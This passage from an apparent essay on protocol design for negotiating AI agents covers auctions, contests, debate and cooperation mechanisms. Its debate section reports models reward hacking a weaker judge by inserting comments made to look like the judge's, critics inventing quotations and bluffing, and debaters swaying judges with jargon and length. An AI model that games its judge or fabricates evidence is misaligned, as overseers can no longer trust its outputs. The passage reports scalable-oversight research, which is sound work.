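One argument for letting people gain an advantage from better agents is that they have always been free to hire better lawyers or prepare more carefully. A better agent can also create value by finding a buyer that a weaker agent would have missed. If the rules cancelled every advantage, nobody would have a reason to improve their agent. Strong models may also help people who could never afford a professional negotiator. According to Realtid, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT study, made this last point to the Financial Times but warned that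 inequality could grow if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

The price differences are harder to defend than the extra deals. When a stronger agent sells the same bicycle for $27 more, that money moves from the buyer to the seller without creating any value. If both sides upgrade, the advantage largely disappears. In the office market, the seller's $2.68 advantage and the buyer's $2.45 advantage would leave the price only about 23 cents higher, if the two effects add up. Each side would have paid for a better agent and ended up roughly where it started. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, since neither side can safely decline to upgrade. Competition won't correct the problem if people can't tell that their agent is doing badly.

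Equal rules are probably enough when agents bargain over used goods worth a few dollars each. But in bargaining over wages, rents and medical bills, one side is often a large company with the best model available, so there is a strong case for a protocol that makes skill matter less. Several features could do this, though most of the evidence for them is indirect.

The most reliable approach is to have an arbiter or an outside source set the price instead of the agents. If two agents honestly report limits of $910 and $1,000, the arbiter sets the price at the midpoint, $955, whichever models they run on. A more skilled agent can still gain by judging better how far to misreport its limit, but a fixed price from an outside source removes that advantage too. The agents can then concentrate on finding suitable partners, where a better agent benefits both sides.

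Where agents negotiate prices, the workshop can publish what similar slots have sold for. Part of Haiku's loss on the ruby came from opening with too low a price, and a record of past sales would help weak agents avoid that mistake more than it would help strong ones. The record would also help principals. If the furniture maker must approve a deal before it becomes binding, a notice that similar slots sold for $80 less last month would give it a reason to refuse. A summary of the deal alone probably wouldn't give it one, given how little the employees noticed.

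Restricting messages to numbers and fixed terms would limit manipulation, because agents could no longer send persuasive text. It would also remove the warm language that helped agents avoid breakdowns in the MIT competition. The loss might be small, since agents using set message types always reached agreement in Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining task. Those agents had simple goals, though, and in a complicated negotiation free text may be the only way to discover a trade nobody planned.

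Speed also gives sellers an advantage. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market between customers' agents and businesses' agents, found that every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. Order still affects newer models. In a shopping test described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, nine models chose among ten listings, one of which was an obvious fake. They bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first and 34% when it came later. A protocol can reduce this bias by collecting proposals for a fixed period and then showing them all at once, in a different random order to each agent, so that the fastest seller doesn't always come first. Some models will still choose badly. In the same test, Claude Opus never bought the fake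 and Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time.

The workshop could also supply identical agents to both companies. This would eliminate the gap between models, but both companies would have to trust the workshop with their limits. The workshop would also need to have no stake in the price. If it earns a commission on each sale, for example, it has a reason to prefer high prices.

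## Competing through bids and contests

A company that bargains with one partner is in a weak position if that partner can hold out for better terms. When several agents could do the same job, the company can make them compete for it. Competition can lower the price and show who does the work best. It can also reward agents for being fast or for exaggerating, depending on how the protocol picks the winner.

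### The Contract Net

Reid Smith introduced the Contract Net in 1980 so that computers in a network, such as a network of sensors, could share out work. Suppose the milling machine needs a software repair, and the workshop's agent wants to hire another agent to do it:

1. The workshop's agent, acting as manager, announces the task to agents that might be able to do it.
2. Each interested agent sends a bid.
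3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder and tells the others that they have lost.
4. The winner does the repair and reports the result, or reports that it has failed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies these steps to language-model agents, whose bids include a confidence level and estimates of cost and time.

The roles are temporary, so the winner can become a manager by announcing part of the repair to other agents. To limit traffic, Smith proposed that managers should contact only agents that could plausibly do the task, and could skip the bidding if they already know which agent they want. A busy agent can still bid if it states when it will be free.

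Under the original rules, a winner that couldn't finish sent a cancellation and paid no penalty. A self-interested agent could therefore bid for every task and complete only the most profitable ones. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser suggested setting a cancellation fee in advance. With a fee of $30, an agent would drop the repair only for a job that earned at least $30 more. If $30 also covers the workshop's loss, the cancellation leaves neither side worse off.

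### Why a second-price rule rewards honest bids

The Contract Net does not specify how much the winner should be paid. Suppose three agents could do the repair at costs of $10, $14 and $20, and each knows only its own cost. If the winner is paid the amount it bid, no agent should bid its true cost, because winning at that price would gain it nothing. The cheapest agent would like to bid just under $14, but it has to guess that figure. If it guesses too high, the job may go to a more expensive agent.

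Under a second-price rule, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces the case for such rules to a 1961 argument by the economist William Vickrey. Whatever the others bid, no agent can do better than to bid its true cost, because its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives. If all three agents bid honestly, the cheapest wins and receives $14, which is $4 more than its cost. If it bids $12 instead, it still receives $14. If it bids $15, it loses the job and the $4 gain. If the agent with a cost of $14 bids $9 to make sure of winning, it receives $10 and loses $4.

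The workshop pays $14 for a repair that costs the winner $10, but paying the winner its own bid may not be cheaper, because agents would then bid above their costs. Suppose all three agents know that each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $30. In equilibrium, each agent adds a third of the gap between its cost and $30, so the agent with the $10 cost bids about $16.67. Over many such auctions, the workshop pays $15 on average under either rule. The main benefit of the second-price rule is that agents don't have to guess how others will bid, which should help weaker agents most. Some language models still miss the best strategy. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions, one model almost never bid its exact valuation.

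The rule works only if the agents really compete. If the agent with a cost of $14 stays away, the price rises to $20, so the agents have a reason to fix prices among themselves. The workshop could also cheat by inventing a bid of $11 after opening the real ones, then paying the winner $11 instead of $14. An auctioneer that everyone trusts, or a public record of signed bids, makes this harder.

Competition also reduces the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, that a single buyer and seller must sometimes miss a worthwhile trade. Suppose three companies can supply a machine hour at costs of $30, $50 and $55, and three others value an hour at $100, $80 and $60. In an auction that Preston McAfee designed in 1992, the market cancels the least valuable trade and uses that trade's two bids as prices. The remaining buyers pay $60 and the remaining sellers receive $55. Nobody who trades can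 influence their own price, so bidding honestly is again the best strategy. The cancelled trade would have been worth $5, while the two that go ahead are worth $100 in total.

Good rules can even make up for poor bidders. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random. Their market was almost as efficient as one with human traders, but only when the simulated traders were barred from trading at a loss.

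### Inflated claims of ability

A second-price rule gives agents a reason to be honest about their costs, but not about the quality of their work. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) criticises the Contract Net for lacking a thorough way to verify bidders' claimed capabilities. *COALESCE* (2025) says that the skills of language-model agents are often qualitative and their results uncertain, which makes bids hard to compare.

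Suppose a successful repair is worth $40 to the workshop and a failed one is worth nothing. Agent A has a cost of $10 and succeeds half the time, while agent B has a cost of $14 and succeeds 90% of the time. The expected net benefit is $10 from A (half of $40, minus $10) and $22 from B. A bids lower, although B is the better choice. If the workshop asks the agents how confident they are, A can falsely answer 95%.

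The workshop can fix this by extending the second-price auction so that payment depends on the result. It awards the job to the agent with the highest expected net benefit and charges that agent a fee equal to the runner-up's expected net benefit. It then pays the agent $40 if the repair works and nothing if it fails. If both agents are honest, B wins, pays a fee of $10 and gains $12 on average. If A claims a 95% chance of success, it wins with an apparent net benefit of $28, but pays a fee of $22 and loses $12 on average.

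This only works if the workshop can tell whether the repair succeeded and the winner can afford a failure, which would cost B $24. For small agents, a record of past work or a paid trial task may be more practical.

Honest bidders can also mislead the manager. When agents can only estimate how long a job will take, the lowest bid tends to come from the agent that underestimated the most. A manager that always takes the lowest bid should therefore expect jobs to take longer than the winning bidders estimated.

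### Auctions with equal budgets

When agents bid money for a resource, their bids reflect wealth as well as need. A charity with an urgent order may be able to offer only $50 for the Thursday slot, while a large retailer offers $500 for the same slot to fill a routine order.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency. Users' agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority slots. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" for fairness requires that, after the auction, nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

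Equal budgets can meet this standard because everyone faces the same prices. Suppose the workshop offers 20 morning hours and 20 afternoon hours, and each company has 100 tokens. If the sign maker prefers mornings and the furniture maker prefers afternoons, a price of 5 tokens an hour lets each buy all the hours it likes best. Either company could have bought the other's hours for the same 100 tokens, so neither has reason to envy the other. The result depends on the companies' preferences, regardless of their wealth.

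The argument is weaker for indivisible items. If both companies want the only Thursday slot more than anything else, both will bid 100 tokens. The company that loses the tie-break may well prefer the slot to its unspent tokens.

Tomašev and colleagues point out other weaknesses. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, so equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. People who don't have an agent, or don't want one to act for them, have no say in the auction. Fairness may also reduce the total benefit, because some users could have put a larger share of the resources to better use.

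The agents would also need to understand their users' preferences well. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, agents often misjudged their principals' tastes, which suggests that many bids would reflect the wrong preferences. Tomašev and colleagues consider allowing regulated exchange between tokens and ordinary money, but if people could buy extra tokens freely, the rich would regain their advantage. The proposal is promising for resources that a community already shares, though it still needs to be tested with real users.

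### From competition on speed to competition on price

Tomašev and colleagues think agents may come to negotiate ever faster, as trading programs already do in financial markets. Those markets show what can happen when a protocol rewards whoever acts first, and how a different rule can change what participants compete on.

Most stock exchanges trade continuously, processing messages one at a time in the order they arrive. Suppose a trader is offering a share at $100.01 when public news raises its value to $100.10. The trader rushes to cancel the offer while others rush to buy. If ten traders, including the seller, are equally fast, there is a 90% chance that one of the other nine buys the share before the seller can cancel. Traders cover such losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for it. Each trader also has to invest in speed to avoid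 falling behind, which Aldridge describes as a prisoner's dilemma.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that competition had raised the speed traders needed to exploit these opportunities, but had not made the opportunities smaller or rarer. The paper proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trades them all at a single price. A lead of a millionth of a second would then be almost worthless. If nine traders wanted the outdated offer, they would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $100.10.

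Taiwan's stock exchange replaced five-second auctions with continuous trading in March 2020. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) studied 100 of its largest stocks, using Korean stocks as a comparison because the change coincided with the start of the pandemic. Losses to faster or better-informed traders rose substantially, and so did overall trading costs, though other savings cancelled out the increase for the less frequently traded of these stocks. Some measures of price accuracy improved, and others got worse.

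Lee and colleagues (2026), whose research Aldridge reviews, viewed continuous trading more favourably. They found that it improved liquidity and price accuracy for small and medium-sized companies, though fast traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. The two studies cover different companies, so both could be right. Batching seems to protect investors best where trading is heavy and to do the most harm where new information is scarce.

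Other evidence is also mixed. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites an analysis of German electricity data suggesting that batch auctions would reduce trading volume but make prices more accurate and trading cheaper. It also cites a study of auctions lasting less than a second, in which traders lost less to better-informed rivals but the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

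The main drawback of batching is delay, because no new price can form until the next auction. In a 2019 review that Aldridge cites, Europe's markets regulator found that 99.9% of orders in European periodic auctions took their prices from other markets. These auctions therefore depend on continuous trading elsewhere to discover prices.

Exchanges also have little reason to switch to batch auctions. They earn more when people trade more, and Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume rose in Taiwan after the auctions ended. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted the proposal, although *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that batch auctions have become more common in Europe alongside continuous trading.

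The choice is easier for the milling machine. The workshop could collect requests all day and allocate next week's hours at 6 p.m. Changes during the day are unlikely to make the wait harmful, and no company would gain by buying a faster agent.

### When contests waste effort

The losers of an auction usually pay nothing. In a contest, every competitor spends effort, and only the winner gets the prize. Suppose agents seek a slot worth $100 by writing applications, and a better application costs more computing time. In the standard model, which Gordon Tullock introduced, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort:

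expected gain = 100 × (own effort / total effort) − own effort.

If N identical agents each choose the effort that maximises this gain, each spends $100 × (N − 1)/N². Total spending therefore rises from $50 with two agents, who spend $25 each, to $90 with ten, who spend $9 each. Each agent's expected gain, after its costs, falls from $25 with two agents to $1 with ten.

The waste also depends on how strongly effort affects who wins. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) covers a more general model, in which the chance of winning is proportional to effort raised to a power r. An agent that puts in twice as much effort as its rival has odds of 2 to 1 if r is 1, and 4 to 1 if r is 2.

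| Decisiveness (r) | Total spent by two agents | Total spent by ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure lottery) | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $45 |
| 1 | $50 | $90 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 |

A judge that detects every small difference between applications can therefore make a contest more wasteful. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that waste also falls when each additional unit of effort is harder to produce than the last, which has the same effect as a lower r.

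Spending also depends on whether competitors can see each other's moves. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when contestants act one after another, a small number of them can together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. With only two equal rivals, the order makes no difference. In contests with many rounds, however, a competitor that falls behind may become discouraged. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) find in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that this often keeps total spending below the value of the prize, even if the contest could go on for ever.

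All this spending is wasted if the applications have no other use. A second-price auction would give the slot to the company that values it most, and the winner's payment would go to the workshop instead of being used up. A contest makes more sense when the workshop wants the effort itself. If it offers $100 for the best plan to reduce the machine's idle time, the winning plan might save far more than the contestants spend.

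Even then, more contestants are not always better. Ten agents bring more ideas than two, but each puts in about a third as much effort, and they may duplicate most of the work. If the task needs depth, the workshop could choose two finalists based on short outlines and ask only them for full plans.

### Debate before a judge

Debate between AI systems is a contest that produces useful information as a by-product. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI on questions they can't judge unaided. Two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

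In one example of a debate, two agents advise someone on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent only has to find the flaw in the other's last point, rather than list every consideration, so the judge follows a single line of argument.

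This can make very large questions manageable. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a million, and also has to state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. After about 20 such steps, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues set out to test with experiments. In the first, agents revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

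Debates in ordinary language have produced smaller gains. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of claims, one true and one false, about unfamiliar science and technology. Judges chose between the claims before and after reading the arguments. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser that argued for one side, whether or not that side was right.

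| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The experiments involved 507 people. Debate helped them, but individual judges still chose the wrong claim about four times in ten. In most settings, debate did not help AI judges as it helped people. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

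*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

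Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned tricks such as inserting comments made to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, this occurred in about 90% of its answers. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, and the model's accuracy eventually fell.

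When the researchers trained a critic alongside the solver, these tricks did not take over. The critic raised peak accuracy modestly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters for tasks without an answer key because developers can't tell when to stop training.

### When persuasion beats truth

In early trials of the same experiment, the critic won the debate on almost every problem by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

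Instructions alone did not keep the critic honest. One version was told to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the solver's fell. By late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and often quibbled over the wording of the problem. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations and bluffed. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

Manipulation can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had selected manipulations that swayed at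 least one AI judge, so typical arguments may have less effect. The study was also too small to show which techniques worked.

A debater can mislead without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge may reach the right conclusion but take away a slanted view of the evidence, which can affect later decisions. Using several judges doesn't always help. When Carro and colleagues let similar AI judges discuss a case, a minority that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority that started with the wrong one. More diverse panels reversed this pattern.

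When agents are forced to take opposite sides, one that realises it is wrong can't say so. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), judges were right 62.1% of the time when the agents could change their minds, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. That comparison assumes the agents are trying to be honest, whereas debate is meant to work even when one of them is not trying to be.

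### When a contest is worth its cost

A contest is worth running if the work it produces is worth more than all the effort that goes into it, including the losers', and no rule that takes less effort would achieve the same result. Competing applications for a machine slot usually fail this test because an auction can allocate the slot without them. A competition for a better production plan can pass if the workshop scores the plans on the time they actually save. Scoring them on how convincing they sound would mostly produce convincing plans, which may not save time.

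In a debate, the judge must be able to check the decisive claims, for instance by running a test or looking up a figure. Equal word limits and a right of reply make it harder to win by bluffing. If the critic knows no more than the judge, or the judge can't verify anything the critic writes, the workshop would do better to spend the money on an expert or a physical test.

A critic also has to cost less than the losses it prevents. In the pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Suppose the workshop checks 1,000 cutting plans, 100 of them are wrong, and each wrong plan that gets through ruins $50 of material. A critic that performed equally well would save $365 to $500, so it would be worth using only if each critique cost less than about 37 to 50 cents.

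## Making cooperation worthwhile when interests conflict

Bids and contests help decide who gets a slot or a job, but they do little when two companies share a chore that each would rather leave to the other, such as cleaning the milling machine. As before, each company gets 2 if both clean and 1 if neither does. If only one cleans, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. The workshop can add repetition, public records, a mediator or a contract to make cleaning worthwhile without changing what either agent wants.

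### Repetition

Suppose the two companies share the machine shift after shift, and after each shift there is a chance q that they will share another. Both agents clean as long as both companies have always cleaned, and otherwise never clean again. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. An agent that skips the cleaning gains 1 today, because it gets 3 instead of 2, but loses 1 in every later shift, because it gets 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later shifts is

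q / (1 − q),

which equals 1 when q is one half and 4 when q is 0.8. Cooperation can therefore last whenever the chance of another shift is at least one half.

The agents must not know which shift will be the last. If they knew it was Friday's shift, neither would clean on Friday, whatever had happened before. Cleaning on Thursday would then bring nothing in return, so neither would clean on Thursday, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier shift.

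The grim trigger is also unforgiving, since one lost message could end cooperation permanently. A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by cleaning and then copies whatever the other company did last. It sustains cooperation in this game at the same threshold, and it did particularly well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament.

### Reputation

If many companies use the machine and rarely meet the same partner twice, a public log of who cleaned can replace a shared history. A company that cheats still loses 1 per later shift if every later partner checks the log and refuses to clean for it.

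If the log shows only each company's own choices, one cheat can spoil the records of companies that were just protecting themselves. Suppose the sign maker shares a shift with a known cheat and sensibly doesn't clean. Its next partner sees that the sign maker didn't clean, but not why, and may refuse to clean in turn. That partner then has a bad mark too.

A better rule gives a company a bad mark only if it fails to clean when its partner is in good standing. To apply this rule, an agent needs to know who each company's past partners were, what those partners had done before, and so on.

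### Mediation

The workshop could also offer a mediator, a program that companies may allow to act for them and that follows a published plan. If both companies delegate, the mediator cleans for both. If only one delegates, the mediator doesn't clean for that company. The furniture maker's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Sign maker delegates | Sign maker cleans | Sign maker does not clean |
|---|---|---|---|
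| **Furniture maker delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Furniture maker cleans** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Furniture maker does not clean** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the sign maker also delegates. The companies don't have to trust each other, because the mediator never cleans on one company's behalf unless the other has delegated too, but they do have to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

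### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both companies agree that whoever fails to clean pays the other an amount p. If both fail, the payments cancel out. The furniture maker now gets the following payoffs:

| | Sign maker cleans | Sign maker does not clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Furniture maker cleans** | 2 | p |
| **Furniture maker does not clean** | 3 − p | 1 |

If p is greater than 1, cleaning is better in both columns, so it becomes the dominant choice. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a fine of 1.5 in an equivalent game. Once both companies have signed, neither needs to predict what the other will do, and neither pays the fine. However, someone must be able to see who cleaned and to collect any fine.

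Tewolde and colleagues point out that three weaker measures leave defection as the dominant choice: non-binding talk, one side committing itself to a move in advance, and recommendations from a coordinator. They also cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments fail in the prisoner's dilemma if each side can promise them without the other's consent. Later versions therefore require all parties to accept a contract before it takes effect.

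### A general guarantee and its limit

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, each mechanism allows self-interested players to reach the payoffs of the better outcome in an equilibrium that does not depend on empty threats. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation requires the longer records that show partners' partners.

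By the theorem, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but the bad equilibrium remains. If each company expects the other to reject the contract, signing it changes nothing, so neither loses by refusing. If each expects the other not to use the mediator, delegating gives a payoff of 1, the same as not cleaning.

A conditional promise could remove the bad equilibrium in the game with the mediator. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe how an outside party can steer players by promising payments that it never has to make. The workshop could promise a small bonus to any company that delegates while the other does not. Each company would then do better by delegating than by not cleaning, regardless of what the other did. Both would delegate, so the workshop would owe nothing.

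### How language models use the four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether current agents find the better equilibrium. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they counted as two models. They told each of these six models to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the cleaning game.
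- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices are equal, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge $2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business. The business quadruples whatever it receives and decides whether to share the proceeds.
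- In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. A player gets back only half of what it puts in.

With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents could see the last three rounds. In one version of reputation, agents saw only their partner's own recent encounters, while in the other they also saw those of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the agents voted, and the winning proposal took effect. Every combination of models played three times, making over 50,000 decisions.

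On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are the published payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
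| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The averages hide large differences between games. Repetition worked best of all in the trust game but recovered only about a third of the possible gain in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. In those two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, which gave the others little reason to start cooperating.

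Most of the lead that contracts had over mediation came from the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently, and with three players a single refusal can stop a mediator from cooperating. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice, but then picked at random to stay unpredictable. The models also proposed worse mediators in this game, whereas 94% of the contracts they proposed would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the other players did.

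The last column shows what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology. The six models start with equal shares of the population, and those that earn more gain share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the process eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated some of the time. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it eliminated the models that cooperated badly, and nearly full cooperation followed. The method doesn't work for reputation, where partners keep changing.

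This is encouraging, because cheating gave no advantage among these six models. But the simulation only changes how common each model is, so it can't produce a new agent built to exploit a mediator or write one-sided contracts.

### Why reputation lagged

Reputation scored poorly although the theorem covers it, and the longer records the theorem requires made the results worse. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, agents have to interpret a record, and they had no agreed norm for doing so.

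The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. Their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism. They punished defectors by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time, but they did not reward cooperators. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Apart from the Gemini models, the agents also free-rode or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so the records were poor from the start.

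Shorter records and a lower chance of further rounds both improved the results. The second finding is odd, since a good reputation should be less valuable when further rounds are less likely. It suggests that the models' choices didn't depend on future rewards in the way the theory assumes.

Records did no harm when nobody was tempted to cheat. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate but a bad one if they don't. Out of a possible 5 points, agents averaged 4.96 with the shorter records, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism.

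For the milling machine, these results favour a log that uses the rule about good standing to label each company "good" or "bad", rather than one that lists past shifts. Nobody has tested this version in the experiment, and Tewolde cautions that the scores apply to particular implementations, so a different design could change the ranking.

### Who gets the gain from a contract

Contracts produced the most cooperation but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other agents paid it. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.83, Claude 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average in that game varied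 widely between runs, so a few one-sided contracts may explain its low average.

In theory, the results can be even more lopsided. Christoffersen and colleagues study contracts that one agent proposes and any other agent can veto. In the cleaning game, the furniture maker could propose the usual fine plus a signing fee of 1, paid by the sign maker. Both would then clean, which makes the total as high as possible, but the furniture maker would take the whole gain. It would get 3, and the sign maker would get 1, the same as it would get by refusing.

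The same bargaining power removes the bad equilibrium. If the sign maker hesitated, the furniture maker could lower the fee slightly, and signing would then be strictly better than refusing. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without empty threats is efficient under such contracts, as long as the agents can see the full state of the game and write detailed enough terms. A designer who gives one side the power to propose therefore gets a stronger guarantee of efficiency but a less fair division.

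Choosing the proposer by lottery would give each company 2 on average, but one would still end up with 3 and the other with 1. The workshop can do better by writing the contract itself, with a fine of 1.5 and no signing fee. Both companies then get 2, which is also the Nash bargaining solution for this game. If the companies' costs differ, the workshop could use the same solution to set a fee, though this would again depend on honest reports.

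### Contracts and mediators for agents that learn

In realistic settings, cooperation takes many steps, and agents may have different roles. Christoffersen and colleagues use a game called Cleanup, in which agents earn rewards by eating apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish learners all look for apples and the river fills with pollution. In the best arrangement, one agent cleans while another eats.

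A promise to clean would not solve this, because no agent would accept the unpaid job. Voluntary gifts don't change the equilibria either, since a selfish agent has no reason to give. Under a contract, the eater pays the cleaner a fixed amount for each cleaned square and gains more in apples than it pays. With a training method designed for such contracts, separately trained agents came close to the results of a single controller running all of them, and sometimes did better within the same training time.

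*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the mediator learn too. At regular intervals, each agent either commits to the mediator or plays independently until the next interval. The mediator's reward is the sum of the committed agents' rewards. In the cleaning game, maximizing this sum would lead it to the plan described above. If both companies commit, the sum is highest when the mediator cleans for both, and if only one commits, that company does best when the mediator doesn't clean. In other games, the highest sum may require a committed agent to lose out, though its right to leave at the next interval limits how much it can lose.

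Language-model agents can also write the terms of their own agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents cross a board of red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and each player starts with chips of only one colour. A player that finishes gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player that doesn't finish gets nothing. In one version, players promise to provide chips for each other's later steps but can break the promise, so whoever receives help first can refuse to help in return.

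The agents could negotiate three kinds of contract before moving. The first lists the squares that each player will pay for, and software enforces it. The second is written in ordinary language, and a separate model decides at each move whether it applies. The third transfers points when a player reaches the goal. Contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Without them, the agents did badly on boards where only one player needed help.

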